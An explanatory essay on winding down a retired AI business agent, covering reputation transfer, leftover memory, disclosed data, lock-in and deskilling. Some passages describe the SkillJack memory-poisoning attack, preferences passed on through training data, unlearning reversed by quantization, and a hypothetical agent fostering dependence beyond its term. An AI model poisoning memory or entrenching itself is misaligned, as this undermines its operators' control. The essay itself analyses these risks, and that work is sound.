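*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposed extension, would block all transfers of agent identities to prevent the sale of a reputation to a successor that had not earned it. This would stop open sales, but the model behind an identity could still be changed. The block could also make it harder for an agent to give an identity back. If the agent had registered "Parts Desk" under its own account, the wholesaler could not move the identity to the company's account and would have to take over the agent's account instead. A dishonest seller could get around the block in the same way, by handing an account to a buyer.

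### Names as things to buy and sell

Tadelis (1999) studied the trade in names in *What's in a Name?*, which models a firm whose only asset is its name, a summary of its past performance. If customers can't see when a name changes hands, there will always be a market for good names. Tadelis also proved that reliable sellers can't be the only buyers of good names. If they were, customers would pay anyone with a good name what they would pay a reliable seller, so an unreliable seller would want one too, at least until customers found out.

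Suppose that inspecting a delivery costs one of the forty buyers $200, and a bad batch that gets through costs it $5,000. Inspection is then worthwhile if more than 200/5,000, or 4%, of batches are bad. Only 1% of the batches the old agent vouched for were bad, so skipping the inspection led to an average loss of $50 and saved the buyer $150. Now a new agent answers under the same name, and 10% of the batches it vouches for are bad. A buyer who doesn't know about the change still skips the inspection and loses an average of $500 per delivery, $300 more than inspecting would cost. A one-line message about the new agent would be enough to make the buyer resume inspections, provided its staff still remember how to do them.

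But openness can also reduce people's incentive to work hard late in their careers. In a later paper, *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism*, Tadelis studied people who will soon stop working. They would normally have little reason to make an effort, but if they can sell their firm's good name when they leave, they have as much reason to work hard as someone at the start of a career. If changes of ownership become public, the market for names can collapse and weaken this incentive. Collapse is not certain. In some models, customers see the change and stay, because a good customer base is worth most to a new owner who intends to treat it well.

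This matters for a fixed-term agent, which is most likely to become careless in its last month. But the agent doesn't get the money from selling its name, so the incentive belongs to whoever owns "Parts Desk". If the wholesaler owns it, the company has a reason to supervise the last month closely and to keep quiet afterwards about the change of agent.

Marvel and Ye (2008), in *Trademark Sales, Entry, and the Value of Reputation*, are less favourable to the trade in names. In their model, firms that can sell their names collect the full value of their reputation when they leave, but earn a smaller premium for good work while they are active. Because money is worth less to them later, every firm ends up worse off. Allowing sales also usually reduces the number of firms that enter the market, and where entry is expensive, banning sales makes society better off. The case for a ban is weaker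 for AI agents because starting one under a new name is cheap, although earning the trust of forty buyers still takes a year.

### Lobbyists after their senator leaves

It is hard to measure how much a relationship is worth after the job that created it has ended, because people with good contacts often have useful knowledge too. Lobbyists who used to work for members of the US Congress tend to say that clients pay for their knowledge. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) separates the value of contacts from that of knowledge by examining lobbyists' revenue when a senator they once worked for leaves office. These lobbyists still know as much about tax law and committee procedure but have lost a contact in power, so any sudden fall in their revenue should reflect the loss of that contact.

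Lobbyists' revenue fell by 24% when the politician they had worked for left office. *The Power of K Street*, in which the same economists discuss an earlier version of the work, puts the loss at $177,000 a year for a typical lobbyist's practice and reports that it lasted at least three years. The economists considered whether weak lobbyists might have worked for politicians whose careers were already failing. Revenue would then have declined gradually, but it dropped sharply when the politician left. Losing a senior politician also cost more than losing a junior one.

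These lobbyists had left the senator's staff before the drop, and had presumably given back their passes and passwords. They kept earning money from the relationship afterward, and their revenue fell suddenly when the senator left office. The study measures what clients paid for access, so it doesn't show whether the access changed any laws. The remaining 76% of revenue can't be attributed to knowledge alone, since a lobbyist may have other friends in Congress.

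### Chief executives who stay on as chair

In *When the Former CEO Stays On as Board Chair*, Quigley and Hambrick (2012) studied former chief executives' influence on their successors, using 181 changes of chief executive between 1994 and 2006 at companies that made computer hardware, software or electronics. In 51% of cases the old chief executive was board chair when the new one took over, and 39% were still chair a year later. They tracked each company for up to five years and recorded how far it shifted its spending, how many businesses it bought and sold, and who joined and left its senior team.

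Companies changed less while the predecessor was chair. An index of shifts in spending on advertising, research and overheads was about a quarter lower, by the study's estimate, when the predecessor stayed for the whole year. The companies also sold fewer businesses and lost fewer senior managers. Acquisitions and new senior appointments showed no measurable difference. Financial results stayed closer to their old level, and the predecessor's presence prevented large gains more than it prevented large losses.

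A board that wants continuity may keep the old chief executive and discourage change, which would produce the same pattern. Quigley and Hambrick therefore controlled for earlier performance, for whether the company had forced the predecessor out, and for whether the successor came from outside. They also applied a statistical correction for causes they couldn't observe. These steps make the result more credible but don't entirely rule out the board's wishes as an explanation.

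In the year after the predecessor finally left, companies shifted their spending more, sold more businesses, and had more turnover among senior managers, although acquisitions fell. Much of the old chief executives' influence therefore seems to have depended on their presence. If they had permanently changed how their successors thought, their departure should have made little difference.

Neither set of percentages applies to AI agents. A former chief executive who chairs the board still sets the agenda and helps decide the successor's pay, while an agent that has completed its hand-back holds no office. A new chief executive may also avoid changes to spare the old one's feelings, which a replacement agent is unlikely to do. Lobbyists remember their contacts and keep the income, but the wholesaler can delete its agent's memory, and the agent has no income. Unlike a lobbyist, an agent can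 also work for several rival firms at once as separate copies.

The example of the chief executives suggests one precaution for the wholesaler, which is not to require its new agent to consult the old one before changing a supplier. Keeping the old agent available for advice may be useful for a few weeks, but required consultation would give it something like the influence of a former chief executive who stays on as chair.

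### The return of GPT-4o

Users of an AI system can also resist its retirement. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from its chatbot ChatGPT. Many users protested. Some had built their work around the older model, and others described losing a companion. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In February 2026, after about two weeks' notice, it retired the model from ChatGPT despite renewed objections from users.

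The model's past conversations had already given people a reason to act on its behalf, so it didn't have to do anything to get those extra months. It had no means of organising a campaign and didn't need a wish to survive. The model could not steer this influence, and training a model to accept shutdown would not have prevented it.

OpenAI could overrule the users who objected because it had hundreds of millions of others. A wholesaler with forty buyers is in a weaker position. If ten of them said they would order less until the old agent came back, the wholesaler might well reverse the shutdown, even if it had gone perfectly.

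### Notice, non-solicitation and cooling-off

Once the supplier learns by letter that the subagent's authority has ended, it can no longer hold the wholesaler to a new order for seals. The letter doesn't stop a buyer from valuing the agent's opinion, though, and a buyer who learns that the agent is available elsewhere may look for it.

A non-solicitation clause typically bars a former employee from approaching the employer's customers for a set period. Without one, the law gives the employer little protection, since under the Restatement an agent's duty not to compete ends with the agency, and the agent may prepare to compete before then. For an AI agent, the clause would have to bind the company that runs it, because nobody can sue the agent. It would also have to define what it covers, because the provider may sell the same model to thousands of firms, including the wholesaler's competitors,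 and won't agree to keep all of them away from forty buyers. The provider could agree not to reuse the name, the account or the agent's memory of those buyers. Even then, such clauses usually allow customers to make contact first.

A cooling-off period bars some kinds of contact for a time. A 2007 US law made people who leave Congress wait one to two years before lobbying it. The Nation's *Six Months After Leaving Office, Most US Senators Already Land Corporate Boards* reported that the ban had not kept many former senators from joining companies where they could advise business clients on political, policy and regulatory fights. Enforcement has also been a problem. An analysis in the Miami Herald flagged three former members of Congress whose filings suggested that they, or teams they belonged to, had lobbied their old chamber too early.

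d'Este, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2023), in *Shadow Lobbyists*, looked for influence that the official register misses. Lobbyists have to register only if they spend at least 20% of their time for a client on lobbying. The researchers traced former members and staff of Congress who joined lobbying firms without registering, and found that the firms' lobbying revenue rose by 10 to 20% when they arrived. Unregistered recruits with no background in Congress had no comparable effect. The researchers think the 2007 rules made registration more costly for a former official's career and so encouraged people to avoid it, although they did not test this directly. If they are right, the rules moved some influence to where nobody was counting it, much as a partial wind-down duty would give an agent reason to do.

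Waiting may also achieve less with an AI agent than with a person. A lobbyist's memory of an office fades, but an agent's stored memory is unchanged after two years. The delay helps only because buyers move to new jobs or find other sources they trust. The wholesaler could get more from copying the agent's notes on the forty buyers and then having the provider delete the agent's version.

None of these remedies can undo the connection between the pump maker and the bearings manufacturer, who no longer need the agent to find each other. Nor can they make the forty buyers stop trusting the agent, because the buyers correctly believe that it kept its word for a year. A court can decide who pays when someone acts on that belief, and a contract can keep the agent away from the buyers. The wholesaler might change their minds by telling them the agent had been unreliable, but that would be a lie.

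## Information that others already hold

Once the agent returns the $2.1 million to the wholesaler, it no longer has the money. But if a supplier returned the file of sales prices and volumes that the agent sent it, the supplier would still know what was in the file. A bank can account for every dollar, but the wholesaler can't find out how many people at the supplier have read the file, or which of them have since changed jobs.

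The agent had access to the sales figures because it needed them to set prices, but nobody at the wholesaler ever decided whether it could send them out. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that permission to read a document need not include permission to send it to someone else.

The agent passed on information in four forms:

- Facts. Suppliers know a year of the wholesaler's prices and volumes.
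- Advice. In month six the agent told eleven buyers that a certain sealed bearing could run for 8,000 hours before replacement, and they put that figure in their maintenance schedules.
- Text that other AI systems read. The agent kept notes in a memory that the wholesaler's next agent will use, and it left comments in a supplier's ordering portal, where the supplier's own agent reads them.
- Training data. The outside quote service trains its AI model on the messages that customers' agents send it.

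### Stale prices and wrong advice

Suppose a supplier sells the wholesaler 40,000 seals a year at $7.00 each. The supplier used to worry that raising the price would lose the order. The file shows that the wholesaler raised its own price in month eight and sold just as many seals, so the supplier now asks for $7.40. If the wholesaler accepts, the disclosure costs it 40,000 × $0.40 = $16,000 a year.

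The wholesaler can't make the supplier forget, but it can make the file out of date by splitting its orders between two suppliers or changing its own prices. Last year's price list will soon be useless anyway, but the knowledge that the wholesaler's customers tolerate price rises may stay useful for years.

Correcting bad advice is more useful than deleting it. If the manufacturer now says the sealed bearing lasts only 5,000 hours, deleting the agent's old message would not change any maintenance schedule, and the buyers would lose the record of where the 8,000-hour figure came from. A letter with the new figure could prevent breakdowns. But one of the eleven buyers builds machines and has printed the old figure in a manual for its own 200 customers. The wholesaler doesn't know who those customers are, so it has to ask the buyer to pass the correction on.

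### How a note reaches the next agent

An agent's memory can influence its successor even if the two run on different models. For example, a customer's paper mill has a fire in month five, and a clerk tells the wholesaler's agent not to chase the mill for a late payment that month.

1. The agent saves a note of what the clerk said.
2. The memory software converts the note into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and adds it to an index.
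3. In month seven a new message about the mill arrives. The software finds the note through its embedding and gives both to the model, which writes a summary: "The mill has flexible payment terms."
4. In month ten the agent combines several such summaries into a saved instruction to skip payment reminders for customers with flexible terms.
5. In month thirteen the software gives that instruction to the new agent, which stops chasing the mill. Nothing in the instruction indicates that it began as a clerk's remark about a single month.

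*Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes the common design for long-term agent memory as a loop in which software retrieves old memories and a model writes new ones from them. In one test, the model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 turns of conversation. Such a memory therefore consists mostly of the model's own wording.

The clerk's remark was true, but it gained an authority that the clerk never gave it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that learn from their own experience, discusses a test of this problem called AuthMem-Bench. The test pairs histories that contain the same claim from two sources, only one of which had the authority to permit a later action. In one system, labels recording each source's authority cut unauthorised actions from 16.9% to zero over 350 pairs, and the agent completed about as many permitted tasks as before. The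 software has to save these labels with the note, because by month thirteen the wholesaler can't reconstruct them from the wording of the instruction.

### What a rollback has to cover

If the wholesaler deletes the clerk's note, the summary and the instruction remain. *Always-On Agents* (2026), another survey, finds that most systems lower an old record's priority instead of deleting it, so a suitable query can still retrieve it. Deletion also leaves physical copies in unused parts of the database, index files and backups. *Forget the Lineage* finds that version 2.2.1 of mem0, a program for agent memory, copies the text of a deleted memory into its history table.

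Chen and colleagues say a rollback should cover the original memory, summaries, search indices, workflow rules, skills (saved procedures that an agent can reuse), permissions, cached plans, shared documents and outputs that have already left the system. For the mill, this would include a cached plan for next month's invoices and any email that promised the mill more time.

The wholesaler should first quarantine these items, keeping them but preventing any agent from using them, and record which item was derived from which. Deleting the note first may destroy the evidence needed to find the rest. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026), a test of what agents can recover after a deletion, describes a method that removes every summary based on the deleted record and rebuilds it from the remaining records. This works only if the software recorded each summary's sources.

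Skills are especially persistent. Chen and colleagues cite an attack called SkillJack, in which planted records lead an agent to learn a harmful skill. After the researchers deleted the records, 80.0% of the attacks that worked through a skill still succeeded. These records were designed to have an influence that survives deletion, so the figure doesn't show how often an ordinary note's influence would survive.

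The wholesaler can test its rollback by giving the new agent an overdue invoice from the mill and checking whether it sends a reminder. A good result is encouraging but not conclusive, because a surviving instruction may take effect only in other circumstances. In another test that Chen and colleagues describe, all 21 agent set-ups wrote unsafe skills but only 15 still caused harm in a fresh session, so a tester who looked only at fresh sessions would have passed the other six.

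A rollback can repair only the copies that someone finds. The supplier's agent may have saved a summary of a portal comment in its own memory, which the wholesaler cannot inspect. Chen and colleagues surveyed 683 papers and found little evidence on repairing derived copies, even within a single system.

### Preferences that pass through numbers

The quote service's model may learn the wholesaler's prices from the agent's messages and repeat them to others. Training can also pass on a preference that the messages never mention, an effect called subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues demonstrated in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with openly available models:

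1. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved a particular animal, such as wolves, and asked it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. They discarded every answer that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. They trained a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
4. They asked the student about its favourite animal in 50 different wordings, 100 times each.

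Before training, 8.9% of the answers mentioned wolves. After training, up to 50.4% did, but this fell to 12.9% when the researchers removed the standard opening instruction that the student had seen in training. The effect disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) instead of a small add-on. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is fragile.

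Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find the effect after training all the weights, though in a much smaller model, Pythia-160M. They also varied how closely the teacher and student were related. The table gives the share of students that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any comparison student did. The comparison students had teachers with no such preference. The last column gives the typical increase in the probability of naming the animal among the students counted in that share.

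| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison student | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

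Even the last row is more than chance. It represents 774 students, and chance would rarely have produced more than 229.

To find out what carried the preference, Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that preserved only how often the teacher began an answer with each number. This kept 40 to 92% of the effect in the Pythia models and 5 to 36% in the OLMo models. Much of the preference can therefore lie in how often ordinary numbers appear, which a filter that searches for suspicious words would not detect.

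Other researchers have found no transfer between different models. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a Qwen model trained on numbers from an OLMo model that favored cats named cats in 1.2% of answers, compared with 2.0% before training. Transfer between models is more likely when the training material covers a wide range of subjects, according to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026). A year of business messages covers more subjects than lists of numbers do.

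A model can pass on a preference through the scores it gives. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had a student model write made-up words or numbers while a judge model with a favourite animal scored them. The student never saw any text from the judge, yet the student's preference moved towards the judge's animal in 17 of 48 settings. The shifts were small, and the researchers detected none when the judge came from a different model family. Judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers could also influence the student's answers.

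The wholesaler's own replacement agent is probably a greater risk than the quote service, which may well use a different model, and that would weaken any transfer. When the wholesaler replaces its agent, it might train a fresh copy of the same model on the old agent's records, or have the old agent grade its successor's practice work. Both resemble the conditions in which researchers found transfer. The experiments mostly concern favourite animals, so it is still unclear whether a liking for one bearings manufacturer would pass on similarly. A check for that exact preference might also miss a related one, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students sometimes acquire a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own.

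### How well machine unlearning works

The surest way to remove data from a model is to retrain it from scratch without that data, which is expensive. Machine unlearning methods are meant to achieve a similar result by adjusting the finished model. In many tests, current methods can stop a model from repeating information, but they often suppress it without removing it.

One common way to bring back unlearned knowledge is quantization, which rounds a model's weights so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Suppose unlearning changes a weight from 0.52 to 0.55, and the rounded model allows only 0.4 and 0.6 in that range. Both values round to 0.6, which erases the change. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) explains that if this happens to enough weights, the model can recover some of what it had supposedly forgotten. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues measured this for unlearning methods designed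 to preserve a model's other abilities. On average, the models retained 21% of the targeted knowledge before rounding and 83% after rounding to four bits, which allows only 16 values per weight. Chen and colleagues add that the knowledge may resurface when someone rephrases a question or trains the model further.

Unlearning also requires someone to specify what the model should forget. The quote service could look for the wholesaler's prices, but it would have no passage to target if the model had picked up a preference from how often ordinary numbers appeared. Only the service can change its model, so the wholesaler would have to trust the service's claim that it had done so.

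### Duties to erase and to tell others

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a European law covering information about identifiable people, requires companies to tell recipients about some erasures. Suppose the agent noted that a buyer at one firm was going through a divorce and would agree to almost anything late on a Friday, and then shared this with a supplier. If the GDPR applies to the wholesaler and it has to erase the note, Article 19 requires it to inform every recipient of the erasure, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If the buyer asks, the wholesaler must also say who the recipients were.

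Article 17(2) covers information that a company has made public. If the agent had posted the note on a trade forum, the wholesaler would have to take reasonable steps to tell other organisations using the note that the buyer wants them to erase their links and copies. Which steps are reasonable depends on the available technology and the cost.

Both articles require the wholesaler to tell others, but neither guarantees erasure, because a recipient may have its own legal grounds for keeping the information. Neither article would normally cover the price file, because the file describes a company's sales, not a person. The end of an agent's term doesn't automatically trigger either article, although the wholesaler must generally erase personal details it no longer needs.

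The wholesaler's agent sent its price file without a confidentiality agreement, so the suppliers never promised to return it. Such agreements often require the recipient to return or destroy documents on request and to confirm in writing that it has. They commonly exempt automatic backups and records that the law requires a company to keep, and some let employees use whatever they remember. Older agreements may not mention AI models trained on the documents.

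American regulators have gone further and made companies delete models. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, to delete facial-recognition models it had built from users' photos. The commission said the company had misled users about the technology. A 2022 settlement required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy any algorithms derived from data its app had collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had to delete images from its facial-recognition system and any algorithms built on them, and direct third parties to do the same.

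These orders punished companies that had obtained or used data wrongly. The wholesaler's suppliers got the price file from an agent that appeared to have authority to send it, so a similar order against them is unlikely. Deleting a model also leaves any models already trained on its answers, and subliminal learning suggests that its preferences could survive in them, especially those closely related to it.

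### The dispute over a CRISPR-like discovery

Even if the wholesaler has a legal remedy, it may not be able to prove that anyone used its information. A recent scientific dispute shows the difficulty. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 copies of its Claude model, working as agents, had searched DNA data for 21 hours and found a previously unnoticed enzyme system in viruses. Part of it resembles CRISPR, the basis of a widely used gene-editing tool. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits the discovery to Claude, "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

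*Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) covered the dispute for CNN in October. According to Recul's summary of the CNN story, *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre had described the same patterns in unpublished doctoral work at the University of Copenhagen. Mestre kept drafts and analyses in a private Claude account and told CNN that Claude's result was "essentially the same finding". Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, admitted being unable to prove it, and thought it more plausible that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

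Mestre's drafts might have influenced the model, people who knew the field might have steered the agents, or the agents might have found the pattern independently. Each explanation is consistent with the published result. Outsiders don't have all the evidence that could distinguish them, which includes Anthropic's training records, the agents' full instructions, and Mestre's drafts.

Mestre at least had drafts of a specific and unusual finding. The wholesaler knows only that a supplier is asking $7.40 a seal, perhaps because it read the file or because rubber became more expensive. The wholesaler could compare price changes among suppliers that received the file with those among suppliers that did not. A rise of 6% in the first group and 1% in the second would be grounds for suspicion, but the agent may have sent the file to the suppliers that were already the toughest negotiators.

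### Record, notify and correct

The wholesaler cannot take back what the agent disclosed, and it cannot easily prove that someone later used it. Its practical duty is therefore to record each disclosure, notify the recipients where that would help, and correct any information that was wrong. It has to start the record during the agent's term, listing what the agent sent, to whom and under what conditions.

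The suppliers should be asked to keep the price file confidential and not to train models on it. They don't have to agree, but some will want to keep the wholesaler's business. The eleven buyers need the new figure of 5,000 hours, and the quote service needs a list of the messages the wholesaler wants left out of future training.

The wholesaler should replace the clerk's note in the agent's memory with a dated correction: "The mill's extra time ended in month five. Send reminders as usual." If a copy of the old summary survives, a search about the mill may bring up both the summary and the correction, giving the new agent a chance to notice the conflict. If the wholesaler only deleted the note, the new agent would see only the old summary.

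Notices can also do harm. A supplier that never opened the price file may open it after a letter explains how sensitive it is. If the prices are out of date, the wholesaler may do better to record the disclosure without notifying that supplier. It must still tell buyers about the mistake in the 8,000 hours, because a buyer who doesn't hear about it may keep running a worn bearing until it fails.

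## Systems and skills that have come to depend on the agent

A letter can correct a wrong maintenance figure, but it can't replace the ordering system the agent built. The wholesaler's staff still use that system every day in month thirteen. It works, but the company will have trouble when the system needs changing, because nobody there knows how to change it.

Dependence like this forms in small steps:

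1. In month two the agent's system runs beside the old ordering software, and two purchasing clerks compare the results every Friday.
2. In month three the warehouse connects its scanners to the new system. The accounts department follows in month five.
3. In month seven the wholesaler cancels the old software, which nobody has opened for weeks.
4. In month nine one clerk moves to sales and the other takes a job elsewhere.
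5. By month twelve the agent has rewritten the reorder rules eleven times, and the clerks' notes describe rules that no longer exist.

Most of these steps saved time or money, and the wholesaler took several of them itself. An agent with a goal that extended beyond its term would have had a reason to encourage them, but an agent without one could easily have left the wholesaler in the same position.

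### What it costs to leave the ordering system

A switching cost is the one-off cost of moving from one system or supplier to another. These invented figures show how the wholesaler's switching cost grew over the year:

| | End of month three | Month thirteen |
|---|---|---|
| New software and set-up | $0 | $25,000 |
| Working out the current reorder rules | $4,000 | $30,000 |
| Reconnecting scanners, accounts and supplier portals | $6,000 | $24,000 |
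| Training or hiring purchasing staff | $2,000 | $16,000 |
| Running both systems side by side | $6,000 | $15,000 |
| Total | $18,000 | $110,000 |

Suppose the agent's provider offers to keep maintaining the system for $6,000 a month, while a standard package and a part-time clerk would cost $3,500. Switching saves money if *S* < *n*(*p* − *q*), where *S* is the switching cost, *n* is the number of months the wholesaler will use the system, *p* is the monthly cost of staying and *q* is the monthly cost of the alternative. Over three years, the monthly savings total 36 × $2,500 = $90,000. Switching at the end of month three would have left the wholesaler $72,000 better off, but switching in month thirteen would leave it $20,000 worse off, although neither monthly price has changed.

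The provider can also use the switching cost to raise its price. It can charge up to *q* + *S*/*n* before the wholesaler would do better to leave. That limit is $4,000 a month at the end of month three and about $6,556 in month thirteen.

The wholesaler could instead pay nobody and leave the system alone. That costs nothing until a supplier changes its file format, and then the company has to choose between the same two options in a hurry. A system that is expensive to replace can still be a good one. If it orders parts better than the clerks did, keeping it is sensible even at the higher price.

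### Code that only the agent has worked through

The $30,000 estimate for working out the reorder rules may be too high, because AI models have become very good at reworking large programs. If another model could do the job for $5,000, the total would fall to $85,000 and switching would pay after all.

The best-documented example is Bun, a program for running and packaging JavaScript code. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude translated Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into another language, Rust, in 11 days. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun and now works for Anthropic, first spent about three hours with Claude writing a translation guide and tried it on three files. Up to 64 copies of Claude then worked at once, some translating files and others checking the translations for mistakes without seeing the translators' reasoning.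 The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

The rewrite does not show that the Bun team has lost the ability to understand and maintain its own software. Sumner had Claude keep the old structure so that anyone who understood the Zig code could follow the Rust code. He also read much of the Rust code alongside the original, and the team had a test suite with more than a million separate checks. By July the team had found and fixed 19 faults introduced by the rewrite, and the new version also fixed 128 old ones.

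In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, objects that the team shipped a million lines of code that people had not reviewed. He asks why anyone should trust the tests with the new code if they missed so many faults in the old code. This is a fair point about the tests, but Sumner also relied on the AI reviewers and on comparison with the original code.

When agents write a program from scratch, there is no original to compare it with. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes one such program that reached about a million lines in five months. Three engineers at least directed the agents throughout, whereas the wholesaler's staff only used the result of the agent's work.

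Willison (2026) quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, who argues that programming languages used to lock a project in, but that Bun could now move to almost any language in a week or two. Gergely writes in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that such a move needs a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely thorough test suite, and a willingness to spend a lot on AI without knowing how well it will work. The wholesaler could find the money, but it has no such engineer and no tests.

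The wholesaler could have asked for the tests during the term. Each one would describe a situation and the right response, such as "40 seals in stock, 60 on order from customers, so buy 100". Bun's tests were in a different language from the program, so they worked equally well on the old version and the new one. With a few hundred such tests, the wholesaler could give the job to any contractor or AI model and check the result.

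Tests taken from the existing system would also preserve its mistakes. Bun's translation copied a small counting error from the Zig code. The error had caused no trouble in Zig, but Claude also set a limit on stored file names far too low, so real projects ran into the error and crashed.

A faithful translation of the ordering system would keep the agent's choices, including its unexplained preference for certain suppliers. The wholesaler would no longer need the agent, but it would still buy parts the agent's way until somebody reviewed the rules themselves.

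### Names and storage that other systems still call

Outsiders can come to depend on a system without its owner knowing. In March 2016 the programmer Azer Koçulu removed more than 250 packages from npm, a public library of JavaScript code, in a dispute over the name of one of them. Another, left-pad, was only 11 lines of code that added characters to the start of a text until it reached a given length. Thousands of programs relied on it, often through other packages, so when it disappeared, developers around the world could not build their software.

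Within minutes another programmer published a replacement under the same name. npm allowed anyone to take over an abandoned name as long as they used a new version number. Many programs required the old version, so they kept failing until npm restored it, about two and a half hours after the failures began. npm then made it harder to remove a package that others depend on.

Koçulu had given up the name completely, and its influence passed to whoever claimed it next. The replacement was harmless, but under the same rule a stranger could have sent harmful code to every program that accepted a newer version.

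watchTowr's *8 Million Requests Later*, published in 2025, shows how often such an opening can arise. watchTowr, a security company, looked for abandoned "buckets", which are named storage spaces on Amazon's cloud service. Companies, governments and software projects had once used them to distribute files. They had since deleted the buckets, but links and programs elsewhere still pointed to the names, and Amazon let anyone register a name that was free.

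watchTowr registered about 150 of them, for a little over $400 including the cost of keeping logs. In two months the buckets received more than eight million requests for software updates, programs, server settings and complete images of virtual machines. The requests came from banks, universities, military networks and government networks in several countries, among them the United States and Britain. One bucket appeared in a 2012 security notice on the website of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, as the place to download a repair.

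watchTowr could have answered any of these requests with a malicious file, but only recorded them. Amazon then took over the names so that nobody else could register them. Eight million requests do not mean eight million vulnerable computers, since one machine can ask for the same file every hour, and some update programs reject files without a valid digital signature. watchTowr also chose owners with many users. Even so, the cost of the experiment was tiny compared with the access it could have given an attacker.

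Suppose the wholesaler's agent set up a storage bucket in month three, and the forty buyers' systems download a price list from it every night. The agent hands everything back, including the bucket's account, which the wholesaler closes to save $12 a month. Closing it lets a fraudster register the bucket's name and publish the same price list with a different bank account for payments.

Keeping the bucket for another year would cost $144. The wholesaler could replace the price list with a notice of the new address and check the logs to see who still uses the old one. A year is a sensible minimum because some systems run only at the end of a financial year. The logs contain network addresses instead of company names, though, so the wholesaler may never identify the last few users.

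### Colonoscopies before and after AI

The wholesaler's two clerks began to lose practice when they stopped buying parts. The most-discussed evidence on whether working with AI weakens a human skill comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Late in 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, and from then on they used it only on some days.

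The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, in the three months or so before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance alone, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

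There are several other possible explanations:

- Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors were busier and may have seen different patients.
- The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls. An unusually good three months will often precede a more ordinary three months, with or without AI.
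- In the later period, doctors who had the AI switched on found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which is still below the 28.4% they had managed without it. AI usually raises detection, so something besides lost skill may have lowered both later figures.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation to the list and notes that the study was not randomised and covered only one country. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. In a reply to letters about the study, Budzyń and two co-authors described it as a way to generate hypotheses and called for proper trials.

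A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before AI was introduced, while it was in use, and after it was removed. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

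| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Once adjusted for differences between patients, neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. Some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase (one did only 14), so the trial could have missed a modest change. Those doctors also gained about a year and a half of practice between the first phase and the last, which might have hidden a loss of skill.

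Both results can be right. When researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, those doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. But the two studies used different AI systems and counted different things, so the comparison is only rough.

The Norwegian trial is closer to the wholesaler's position, because the agent has left. But the doctors in both studies kept doing colonoscopies throughout, while the clerks stopped buying parts altogether, so neither study measures what happens to people who give up a task for months. Even if the remaining clerks recover their skills, the wholesaler will still be without the clerk who left.

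Losing a skill is not always harmful. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the Polish study, point out that doctors who put less effort into spotting growths may put more into other parts of the examination. They think the change becomes unsafe when a hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the AI is missing or wrong. They recommend regular practice with the AI off and separate records of performance with and without it. The wholesaler could similarly have had a clerk order one product line by hand for a week every quarter.

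### Frimpong's six kinds of debris

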